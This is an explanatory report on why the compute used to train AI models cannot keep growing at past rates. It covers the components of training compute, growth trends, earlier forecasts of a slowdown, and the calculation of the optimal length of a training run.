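# Ceilings on scaling: why the time and computing power used to train AI cannot keep growing by orders of magnitude

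## What training compute is made of and how fast it has grown

Training compute is the total arithmetic computers perform to produce an AI model. AI developers have increased it severalfold every year for more than a decade, and much of the progress in AI has come with that increase. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth for the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that pace requires more chips, faster chips or longer training, along with enough electricity, money and data, all of which are limited. How soon those limits slow this growth depends on the components of training compute and which of them have grown.

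A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The computers compare the prediction with the actual next token and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. A training run is this process carried out continuously, from its start to the finished model.

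Nearly all the work in training is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. Chip speed, which is easily confused with training compute, is measured in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and write them in the form 1e26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

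Measures of training compute depend partly on convention. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes Epoch AI's large public database of models, along with the counting rules. Under these rules, the total covers both initial training and later fine-tuning. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and an operation on low-precision numbers counts the same as one on high-precision numbers, even though chips do it faster. The total excludes experiments, and leaving them out can change how models compare. GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, but its whole development, including experiments, probably took more. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

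### Why developers want more of it

Developers pay for this much compute because of an empirical regularity called the scaling laws. In *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues described how a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the loss by the same percentage. The exponent they fitted was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89. That is a reduction of only 11%, but the loss is an average over every token, most of them easy, and small reductions in it have gone together with large changes in what models can do.

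Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times explainer in Italian translation, gave three generations of OpenAI's GPT models the same opening words, "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 produced a rambling phone call between a man named Albert and a woman named Veronica. GPT-2, trained with about 300 times as much compute, wrote a fluent biography full of false facts, including a degree course in Vienna. GPT-3.5, with about 500 times as much as GPT-2, gave a short and mostly sensible answer. Other things also changed between these models, so the comparison illustrates the scaling laws but doesn't test them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that more compute in initial training still improves models, though a growing part of the improvement now comes from techniques that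 developers apply afterwards.

Limits on compute growth matter because a developer who gets an improvement from a tenfold increase in compute needs another tenfold increase to get the same improvement again. Adding a fixed number of chips each year produces smaller and smaller improvements.

### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The total for any run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

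The third factor, utilisation, accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts it at 40% to 70% for the largest training runs, which typically last several months.

The largest AI data centre known in November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so the whole site could in theory do 1.5e21 FLOP per second. Over six months, or about 1.6e7 seconds, it would do roughly 1e28 FLOP at 40% utilisation and about 1.7e28 at 70%.

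The same identity can also be used to check published estimates. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train, or about $2 per chip-hour. At peak speed, H100s would do 8.9e26 FLOP in that many hours. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5e26 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 56%, well within the usual range. The chip-hour and compute estimates both come from Epoch AI and rest partly on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other.

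Training on 100,000 chips for six months provides as much compute as training on 200,000 for three, but the factors that make up training compute have different limits on their growth. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 in total by improving it. Extending a run stops being worthwhile when a run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. The number of chips depends on factories and power plants.

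### Parameters and tokens

A second identity counts the same operations from the side of the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the chips use each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, another 4 FLOP per parameter. The formula is an approximation that leaves out some smaller terms. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters on each token, as most of the largest ones now do, the parameter count should include only the active ones. Unlike the four-factor identity, which holds for every stage of training, the formula fits the initial training on text better than the later stages, in which a model generates long answers and learns from their scores.

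Under this formula, a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They reported in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this on a large scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

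If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, its training compute in FLOP is 120 times the square of its parameter count. Ten times the compute therefore means about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The 1e28 FLOP run in the example above would suit a model of about 9 trillion parameters trained on 180 trillion tokens.

Developers often depart from the rule on purpose. A smaller model trained on more text than the rule recommends needs more training compute to reach the same quality, but less compute each time someone uses it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute save roughly one order of magnitude of compute in use. The 2022 result of 20 tokens per parameter describes how to reach a given loss with the least training compute, so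 it is good for rough estimates of how much data a run needs but a poor guide to what any particular company did.

### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into changes in the speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of the training run. It fitted an exponential trend to each, using data on the leading models by training compute, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamplings of those models to see how much the estimates varied.

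| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplying the three growth rates, 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53, gives only 3.65, which is below the direct measurement. Not every model has a figure for every factor, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x a year, close to the direct measurement.

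Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models and left them out, so the table doesn't include them. Those estimates rose by about 1.1x a year, and including them would attribute about 7% of the growth to utilisation. The broad picture stays the same with utilisation included, and also with a different choice of models or starting year. Using the top five models instead of the top ten shifts the split slightly, with the number of chips accounting for 48% of the growth. Starting earlier, in 2017, raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6x.

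About a third of the growth in training compute came from running the machines longer, and this is the factor that most plainly can't keep growing. If training time grows 1.53x a year, a three-month run becomes a year-long run in a little over three years and a run of more than 17 years after a decade. If training time had stayed constant and the other factors had grown as they did, training compute would have risen by about 2.7x a year instead of 4.2x.

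### The current pace and the largest known run

Growth since 2020 has been somewhat faster than the average since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top five models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, compute doubles about every five months, and the total rise has been about 10,000-fold. Our World in Data, which covers a wider set of models, reports growth of 4.3x a year since 2010. Small differences in the annual rate compound quickly. Five years of growth at 5x a year multiplies compute by about 3,100, compared with about 1,300 at 4.2x.

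OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 9.4e26 FLOP. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that most developers train on (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about three and a half months to reach the estimated total, which is a plausible length for a run.

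OpenAI's own series of models shows how uneven the growth has been. The first four estimates are those Bhatia used.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5e21 | about 280 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6e24 | about 520 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | about 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4e26 | about 45 |

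All of these figures come from Epoch AI, so the newspaper's numbers don't independently confirm the institute's. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) identifies Epoch AI as the source of Bhatia's figures.

The last row's factor of 45 over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is only about 3x a year. The industry's records show a similar pattern. Epoch AI dates the first model above 1e26 FLOP to February 2025 (Grok 3). Grok 4 then held the record at about 5e26, and GPT-6 Astra used not quite twice that. This could be read as a slowdown that has already begun.

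The 5x trend is reasonable as an average over six years, but the data are too thin to tell whether it still held in 2026. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The seven largest known runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none to Anthropic, another leading developer. Larger runs may well have happened without a public estimate. The existing estimates are also imprecise. Even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" have a 90% range of a factor of three either way, and for "speculative" ones it is a factor of 31.

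Hardware doesn't seem to have limited the largest known training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of late 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs every month. GPT-6 Astra took about 45 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which such a site could supply in roughly two months.

### Better algorithms

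Counting FLOP misses algorithmic progress, in which researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute, such as better model designs, better training recipes or cleaner data. One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.8x and 6.3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this estimate for its calibration.

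Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute, which is the amount of arithmetic a developer using the old methods would have needed to get the same model. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 2.7x, effective compute grows about 13x. Training compute, meaning chips and the hours they run, then supplies about three-fifths of the growth in logarithmic terms. The multiplication assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which is not always true. Because some methods help only in large runs, a slowdown in training compute would also lower the gain from algorithms.

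## What it means for an axis of scaling to have a ceiling

When an axis of scaling reaches its ceiling, training compute goes on growing, but without the part of its growth that came from that axis. The argument that growth must slow has four steps:

1. Training compute is a product of factors, so its growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude a year, is the sum of theirs.
2. Some of the factors have a maximum. A run can't usefully last for decades, a developer can't use more than all of the world's AI chips, and the world can't spend more than its whole income on them.
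3. The other factors have no maximum in sight, but they grow at limited rates.
4. Once the factors with a maximum have reached it, training compute can grow only as fast as the others.

The number of chips a developer can use depends on the world's computing capacity and the developer's share of it. That capacity depends on how much of its income the world spends on chips, and on price-performance, which is how much computing a dollar of hardware buys. Once duration, utilisation and both shares reach their maximum, only income and price-performance can still grow. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. If that continues and the economy grows 2% a year, training compute would grow about 1.5x a year, compared with 5x a year since 2020. A tenfold increase would take five and a half years instead of 17 months.

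Growth would slow to that rate gradually. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that even with flat spending, the stock of chips keeps growing for years, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running.

Steps 1 and 4 are arithmetic. Step 2 is hard to dispute in general, but it isn't very informative until someone estimates each maximum. Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because AI itself might speed up economic growth or chip production.

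### Four kinds of limit

The word "can't" in step 2 covers several different things.

| Kind of limit | Example | What would move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physically impossible | Getting more than 100% of a chip's peak speed | Nothing |
| No longer efficient | A training run of several years | Slower progress in chips and methods |
| Not available by a given date | Ten more gigawatt data centres next month | Time |
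| Not affordable | A run that costs a tenth of the world's income | Higher expected returns, or a richer world |

The ceiling on training duration is a limit of efficiency. A ten-year training run is physically possible, but Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that developers who started in its last year would completely outclass it. The limit would loosen if progress slowed and waiting to start became less valuable.

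A limit of availability always applies at a particular time. In 2023, no developer could have trained on 1.5 million H100-equivalents at one site at any price, but by late 2026 such a site existed. A forecast that leaves out the date makes a delay look like a permanent barrier. Affordability can change within months, in either direction, because it depends on what investors expect to earn.

### The trivial claim and the useful one

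Exponential growth cannot continue for ever. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5x a year. If that rate continued from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, a single run would cost more than the world's annual economic output by about 2035. Nobody expects this to happen, but knowing that it won't doesn't help anyone decide whether to build a data centre in 2027.

A useful claim says roughly when growth will slow, and at what scale. For each factor it needs the current level, the maximum and the growth rate:

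years until the ceiling = log(maximum ÷ current level) ÷ log(growth per year)

The date when a factor reaches its ceiling depends on the logarithm of its maximum, so a large mistake about the maximum may hardly matter if the factor is growing fast. For a cost that rises tenfold a year, getting the maximum wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by one year. At 3.5x a year the same mistake shifts it by 1.8 years, and at 1.33x a year by eight. Mistakes about the growth rate matter more. If a cost grows half as fast as forecast, in orders of magnitude a year, it takes twice as long to reach the ceiling.

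### When one factor stops

Training time will probably reach its ceiling first. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 1.4x a year for the largest language models since 2020, compared with 1.53x a year since 2018. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, and that training runs will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

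If total compute grows 5x a year and longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4, then compute would grow about 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4) if training duration stopped increasing. Given the uncertainty in the duration trend, the range is 3.3x to 3.8x. At 3.6x a year, compute would rise about 580-fold over five years instead of 3,100-fold.

Developers could use more chips to make up for the growth that used to come from longer training runs. To keep computing power growing 5x a year, they would have to increase the number of chips in a run by about 2.4x a year, which is 1.4 times the 1.7x rate since 2018. Epoch AI suggests they could do this by building training clusters faster or by spreading one run over several clusters. Either way, the number of chips would reach its own limits sooner.

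### Gains that come only once

A developer's share of the world's chips is limited in the same way, but has more room left to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs*, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total, so its growth slows from 4x a year to 3x.

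The move from 20% to 80% is a one-time gain. It multiplies compute by four, and the developers keep that increase, but it adds nothing to growth afterwards. While the move is under way, it looks just like a lasting trend, so extrapolating from a few years of fast growth is risky.

Several other sources of recent growth are of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users, and in 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Such a company can make its next run bigger by taking chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for one or two years after growth in the company's total compute slows.

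The speedup from using fewer bits per number also has a ceiling. Developers have sped up their chips by moving from 32 bits per number to 16 and then partly to 8. But 32 bits can be halved only five times before reaching a single bit, and models may well stop training properly before that.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI was growing rapidly through gains that could be made only once. He estimated that effective compute would rise by about ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s, whereas Moore's law (the long-running trend in chip improvement) delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best. He expected three sources of this growth to run down by the early 2030s. Spending on a model had started at a million dollars and was heading towards clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, after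 which it could rise only with the economy, at about 2% a year. Chip designers would have finished specialising their chips for AI, and most of the talented scientists who could improve the algorithms would already be working on them. If this growth didn't produce AGI (AI able to do the work of, for example, an AI researcher), he expected a "long, slow slog" to follow.

He used the ceiling to argue that AGI was likely to come soon, a view he summarized as "this decade or bust". If nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, he reasoned, the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude rather than years. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. If developers cover one order of magnitude a year for five years and a quarter of one a year after that, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the first five years and a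 2.5% chance in each later year.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about compute has held up so far. He expected growth of half an order of magnitude a year after GPT-4, and the 45-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra works out at 0.47 orders of magnitude a year. The slowdown he predicted is better supported for spending and chip specialisation than for algorithms, which have no obvious maximum and which he called the most uncertain part. He also thought that AI able to do AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, so the slowdown depends on such AI not arriving first.

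### An estimate of the level

A forecaster can also skip the growth rates and estimate the largest training run anyone could ever pay for. Dewey (2021), in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, multiplied a budget by the amount of computation a dollar could buy. (A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that aims only for the right order of magnitude.) His budget ranged from $1 billion, comparable to the cost of a Mars lander, to $100 billion, comparable to the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each cost about 1% of US GDP a year at their height. A dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP of training in 2020, and he guessed that 20 to 50 years of progress would raise this to between 1e19 and 1e23. He therefore estimated that the largest run would use 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP.

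Four of the six orders of magnitude in that range come from the price of computing and the other two from the budget. Dewey didn't regard the top of it as a firm upper bound, and by mid-2022 he thought the page already felt out of date.

The bottom of the range now looks close. Grok 4's training got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, ten times better than in 2020, which matches the faster of the historical trends Dewey considered. At that price 1e28 FLOP would cost $10 billion, and Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about six months. Dewey was about right on price, but budgets rose much sooner than he expected.

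### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted an end to the growth of training compute since at least 2018. In May of that year, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI expected cost and physics to limit the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years, and noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware.

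Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system and the largest experiment at the time, had cost perhaps $10 million. After allowing for cheaper chips, Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set a maximum of $20 billion for a private company, about the research budget of Amazon or Google, and $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP. The company maximum is 2,000 times AlphaGo Zero's cost, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, so companies could sustain the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. Governments could sustain it for 5 to 6 years. If specialised chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last about 10 years.

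The trend had already ended. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6e23 FLOP in 2017, and GPT-3 took about 3.1e23 in 2020. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds, and the trend did end before them. But GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million by Lyzhov's figures, so the trend ended at less than a thousandth of the amount at which Carey expected companies to run out of money.

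Part of the explanation is that tenfold growth a year never described the long-run trend well. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* later put the doubling time since the early 2010s at about six months, or 4x a year, and concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's figure had assumed growth roughly twice as fast as it was.

In July 2019, VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) quoted Jérôme Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, as saying that compute would keep growing but more slowly, because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". He was right about that, but wrong about cost that December. In an interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum and Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, he told *Wired* that an experiment cost seven figures and that the cost was "not going to go to nine or 10 figures", because nobody could afford it. The cost of Grok 4 reached nine figures within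 six years.

The most thorough of these forecasts was *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It extended the 3.4-month doubling and priced it at Google's cloud rates. The largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year's spending on the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. On the same trend, one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025, or by the end of 2026 if ten times as many chips were available. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

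That prediction was correct, as it was almost certain to be. The old trendline would have put the largest run of September 2026 at about 1e31 FLOP, some 10,000 times what GPT-6 Astra used. Lohn and Musser's predictions about what would come next were less accurate. They expected AI research to turn partly away from "the dominant strategy of the past decade" towards better algorithms and narrower applications, and they advised governments to invest more in researchers than in computing power. Algorithms did improve, but developers also raised training compute about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. Its growth had slowed from 10x a year to 4x or 5x, which is still extremely fast.

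They also thought communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could split the training across many more processors. Their example of a very large system used 4,480 GPUs, while GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000.

Also in 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* repeated Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time. It found that the growth could last about 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how fast computing became cheaper, and gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%. Changing the growth rate moved the ceiling from the early 2020s to 2030 or later. Epoch AI also projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 8e25 FLOP, with a range of 2e25 to 1.4e26. Grok 4 used 5e26, more than three times the top of the range. The projection was too low despite using a much better growth rate than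 Carey's, although Epoch AI had described its figures as extrapolations and not as its best guess.

### Whether limits move

The obvious objection, given this record, is that ceilings can rise. Pesenti's limit was reasonable for a company in 2019, but AI then became valuable enough for investors to pay far more. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that quarterly rate, it would spend about twice as much in a year as the limit Carey set for a private company's largest experiment, although Anthropic's total covers much more than one training run. Even now, financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute, according to an August 2026 case study of Anthropic summarised on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

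The objection is good against anyone who treats a limit of availability or affordability as if it were physical. It is weaker against the claim that growth will slow, because moving a limit takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A developer that wants its capacity to grow 5x a year, and has to order everything 2.1 years ahead, must order about 29 times its present capacity today, before it knows whether the previous increase paid off. Epoch AI adds that the delays accumulate, so larger amounts of compute take longer to bring into use. Even if every limit eventually moves, growth will slow if each takes longer to move than the one before.

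Spending also has less room to grow than it once did. In 2018 the cost of the largest experiment could have risen 20,000-fold before reaching 1% of US GDP, while the cost of Grok 4 could rise only about 700-fold. Epoch AI calculates that total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is nearly 1% of everything the world produces, so it could rise only about a hundredfold even if the world bought nothing else. People who said in 2019 that nobody could afford more were wrong, but spending was then a tiny fraction of the economy, so their error is weak evidence against forecasts that start from 1% of it.

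Step 3 of the argument could still change. Carey noted that the trend he was studying could last much beyond a decade only if economic output began to grow tenfold a year, which he thought only extremely powerful AI might bring about. The current trend would require less growth than that, but Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion for the late 2020s. Once the leading developers are using most of the world's chips, keeping their compute growing 4x a year would require investment to more than double annually from around $1 trillion, which is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

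## Why a very long training run loses to one that starts later

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training early and have more time, or start late and have better chips and methods. Beyond a certain run length, the developer gains less from starting earlier than from waiting. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated this length in *The longest training run* (2022) and added a case missing from the original in May 2026. Their answers range from six and a half months to 3.6 years, depending on what improves during the wait and what the developer can still change after training begins.

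### The trade-off with better chips alone

In the simplest case, a developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline, buys all its chips on the day the run starts, and uses them until the deadline. A dollar buys more computing the later the developer spends it. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, or grows by a factor of about 1.32 a year. The calculation is easier with a continuous growth rate, g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Here g is 0.281.

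The optimal length, L, follows in four steps:

1. A dollar spent L years before the deadline buys exp(−gL) times as much computing power as a dollar spent at the deadline.
2. Those chips run for L years, so the compute per dollar is proportional to L × exp(−gL).
3. Lengthening the run raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/L and lowers the second at a rate of g.
4. The gain and the loss balance when 1/L = g, so the best length is L = 1/g.

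The optimal run lasts as long as it takes for the price-performance of chips to improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7, whatever the growth rate g. With g at 0.281, that takes 3.6 years.

Suppose one developer starts training ten years before the deadline and another starts one year before it, with the same budget. The first trains for ten times as long, but its money bought only about a twelfth as much computing power, so it ends up with about 20% less total compute than the second.

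The result doesn't really depend on a fixed deadline, which few developers have. Sevilla and colleagues imagine many developers starting runs at different times. Among the runs that finish in any given quarter, the one closest to the optimal length will have used the most compute. A developer who trains for longer will have used less compute than another who started later and finished in the same quarter.

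### Slow computers and slow starships

Astronomers at the University of Arizona had found the same rule in 1999. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates the earliest date by which a fixed amount of work can be finished. If computer speed grows at a rate g per month, a calculation that takes N months on today's computer will take N × exp(−gs) months on one bought s months from now. The total time, including the wait, is s + N × exp(−gs). Waiting another month brings the finish date forward as long as it shortens the calculation by more than a month, which stops being true when the calculation has shrunk to 1/g months.

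"The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations" takes Moore's law to mean that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. If g is the corresponding growth rate, 1/g is about 26 months. Any calculation that would take less time than that should start at once, and any longer one should wait until it would take 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months today should wait a year, and would then finish 3.25 months sooner than if it had started immediately. The saving is small because 41 months isn't far above 26. A calculation that would take 20 years today could be finished in about seven, including a wait of almost five years.

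Other scientists also used the rule. *Computational Asteroseismology*, on the vibrations of stars, cites it when planning a successor to a specialised parallel computer. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since that machine was finished. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same calculation under the heading "When not to compute", and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

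The problem is better known from space travel. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew spends 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an "incentive trap", because travellers who expect a faster ship to overtake them may never leave. He showed that there is still a best time to leave.

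His example was Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, a probe moving at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of NASA's New Horizons, would take 12,000 years to get there. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's solution, which was to wait about 635 years and then make the trip in 145. That travel time is again 1/g, with speed doubling every century. Travellers who waited 690 years could make the trip in 100, but they would arrive about ten years later than those who left at the best time.

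Waiting helps less when progress is slow or the trip is already short. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since an 1804 steam locomotive. At that rate, waiting would not lead to an earlier arrival at a star that a ship could already reach within about 22 years.

An AI company that puts off a very long training run can use its chips for shorter runs and experiments, then start the big run later with what it has learned. The argument against very long runs therefore holds despite an objection from a reader of Centauri Dreams, who said that progress depends on people not waiting. In 1982 he had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But he argued that nobody would have developed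 the fast computers without sales of the slow ones, and that he would have learned nothing while he waited. The same is true of AI, where purchases of today's chips help pay for the next generation and today's experiments lead to better algorithms.

### Adding algorithms, budgets and upgrades

A training run that starts later also benefits from better algorithms. If the developer must fix its methods at the start, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency adds to that of chips. Sevilla and colleagues used Hernandez and Brown's estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Adding the rate for chips gives 0.822, which shortens the optimal run from 3.6 years to 1.2.

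Budgets have grown even faster. In the data that Sevilla and colleagues used, the compute in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 a year. They attributed 0.281 of that to cheaper computing and the remaining 1.03, or 2.8x a year, to higher spending. A developer that must buy all its chips at the start therefore has a strong reason to wait for a larger budget. The optimal training run lasts 9.1 months when chips improve and budgets grow, and 6.5 months when algorithms improve as well.

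But a developer can also save a half-trained model and resume training on more chips. This lets the developer start with the money it has and add chips to the run as more money arrives. Waiting still makes the first purchase larger, but it reduces later purchases by the same amount. The effect of rising budgets cancels out, leaving only the improvement in chips, so the optimal training length returns to 3.6 years.

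In 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines these mid-run purchases with better algorithms. The developer can add chips at any time but keeps the methods it started with. The longest worthwhile run is then 10.2 months, rather than the 1.2 years it would be if budgets cancelled out again. When a budget grows quickly, most of the compute in a run comes from chips bought late, so the first few months contribute little. But starting those months earlier means all the later chips run older methods.

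| What improves over time | Chips added during the run? | Optimal length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues expect these figures to be too high, if anything. They assume smooth, predictable progress, but a developer that doesn't know what next year's chips or methods will be like has a reason not to commit to a long project. They also assume that developers buy their chips. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity should instead wait until shortly before the deadline, then rent many chips for a short time.

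### The optimum at current rates

The 1.2-year figure relied on a measurement of algorithmic progress in image recognition, made before most of the work on language models. Emberson and Edelman (2025) recalculated that case with newer numbers for Epoch AI in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*. They put algorithmic progress at 3x a year and price-performance improvement at 1.35x a year, so effective compute per dollar rises about 4x a year. That makes the optimal run 8.6 months long, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The largest runs are on course to reach this limit of about nine months around 2027.

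Chips have since improved faster than that, by 1.49x a year according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. With that rate and the same 3x for algorithms, the optimum falls to about 8 months:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.49) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.40) = 0.67 years

The shorter optimum would bring the date forward by two or three months. Uncertainty about algorithms affects this optimum much more than uncertainty about chips. The optimum falls from 11 months to 5.5 across Emberson and Edelman's range for algorithms (2x to 6x), but only from 8.5 months to 7.5 across Epoch AI's whole range for chips (1.36x to 1.66x).

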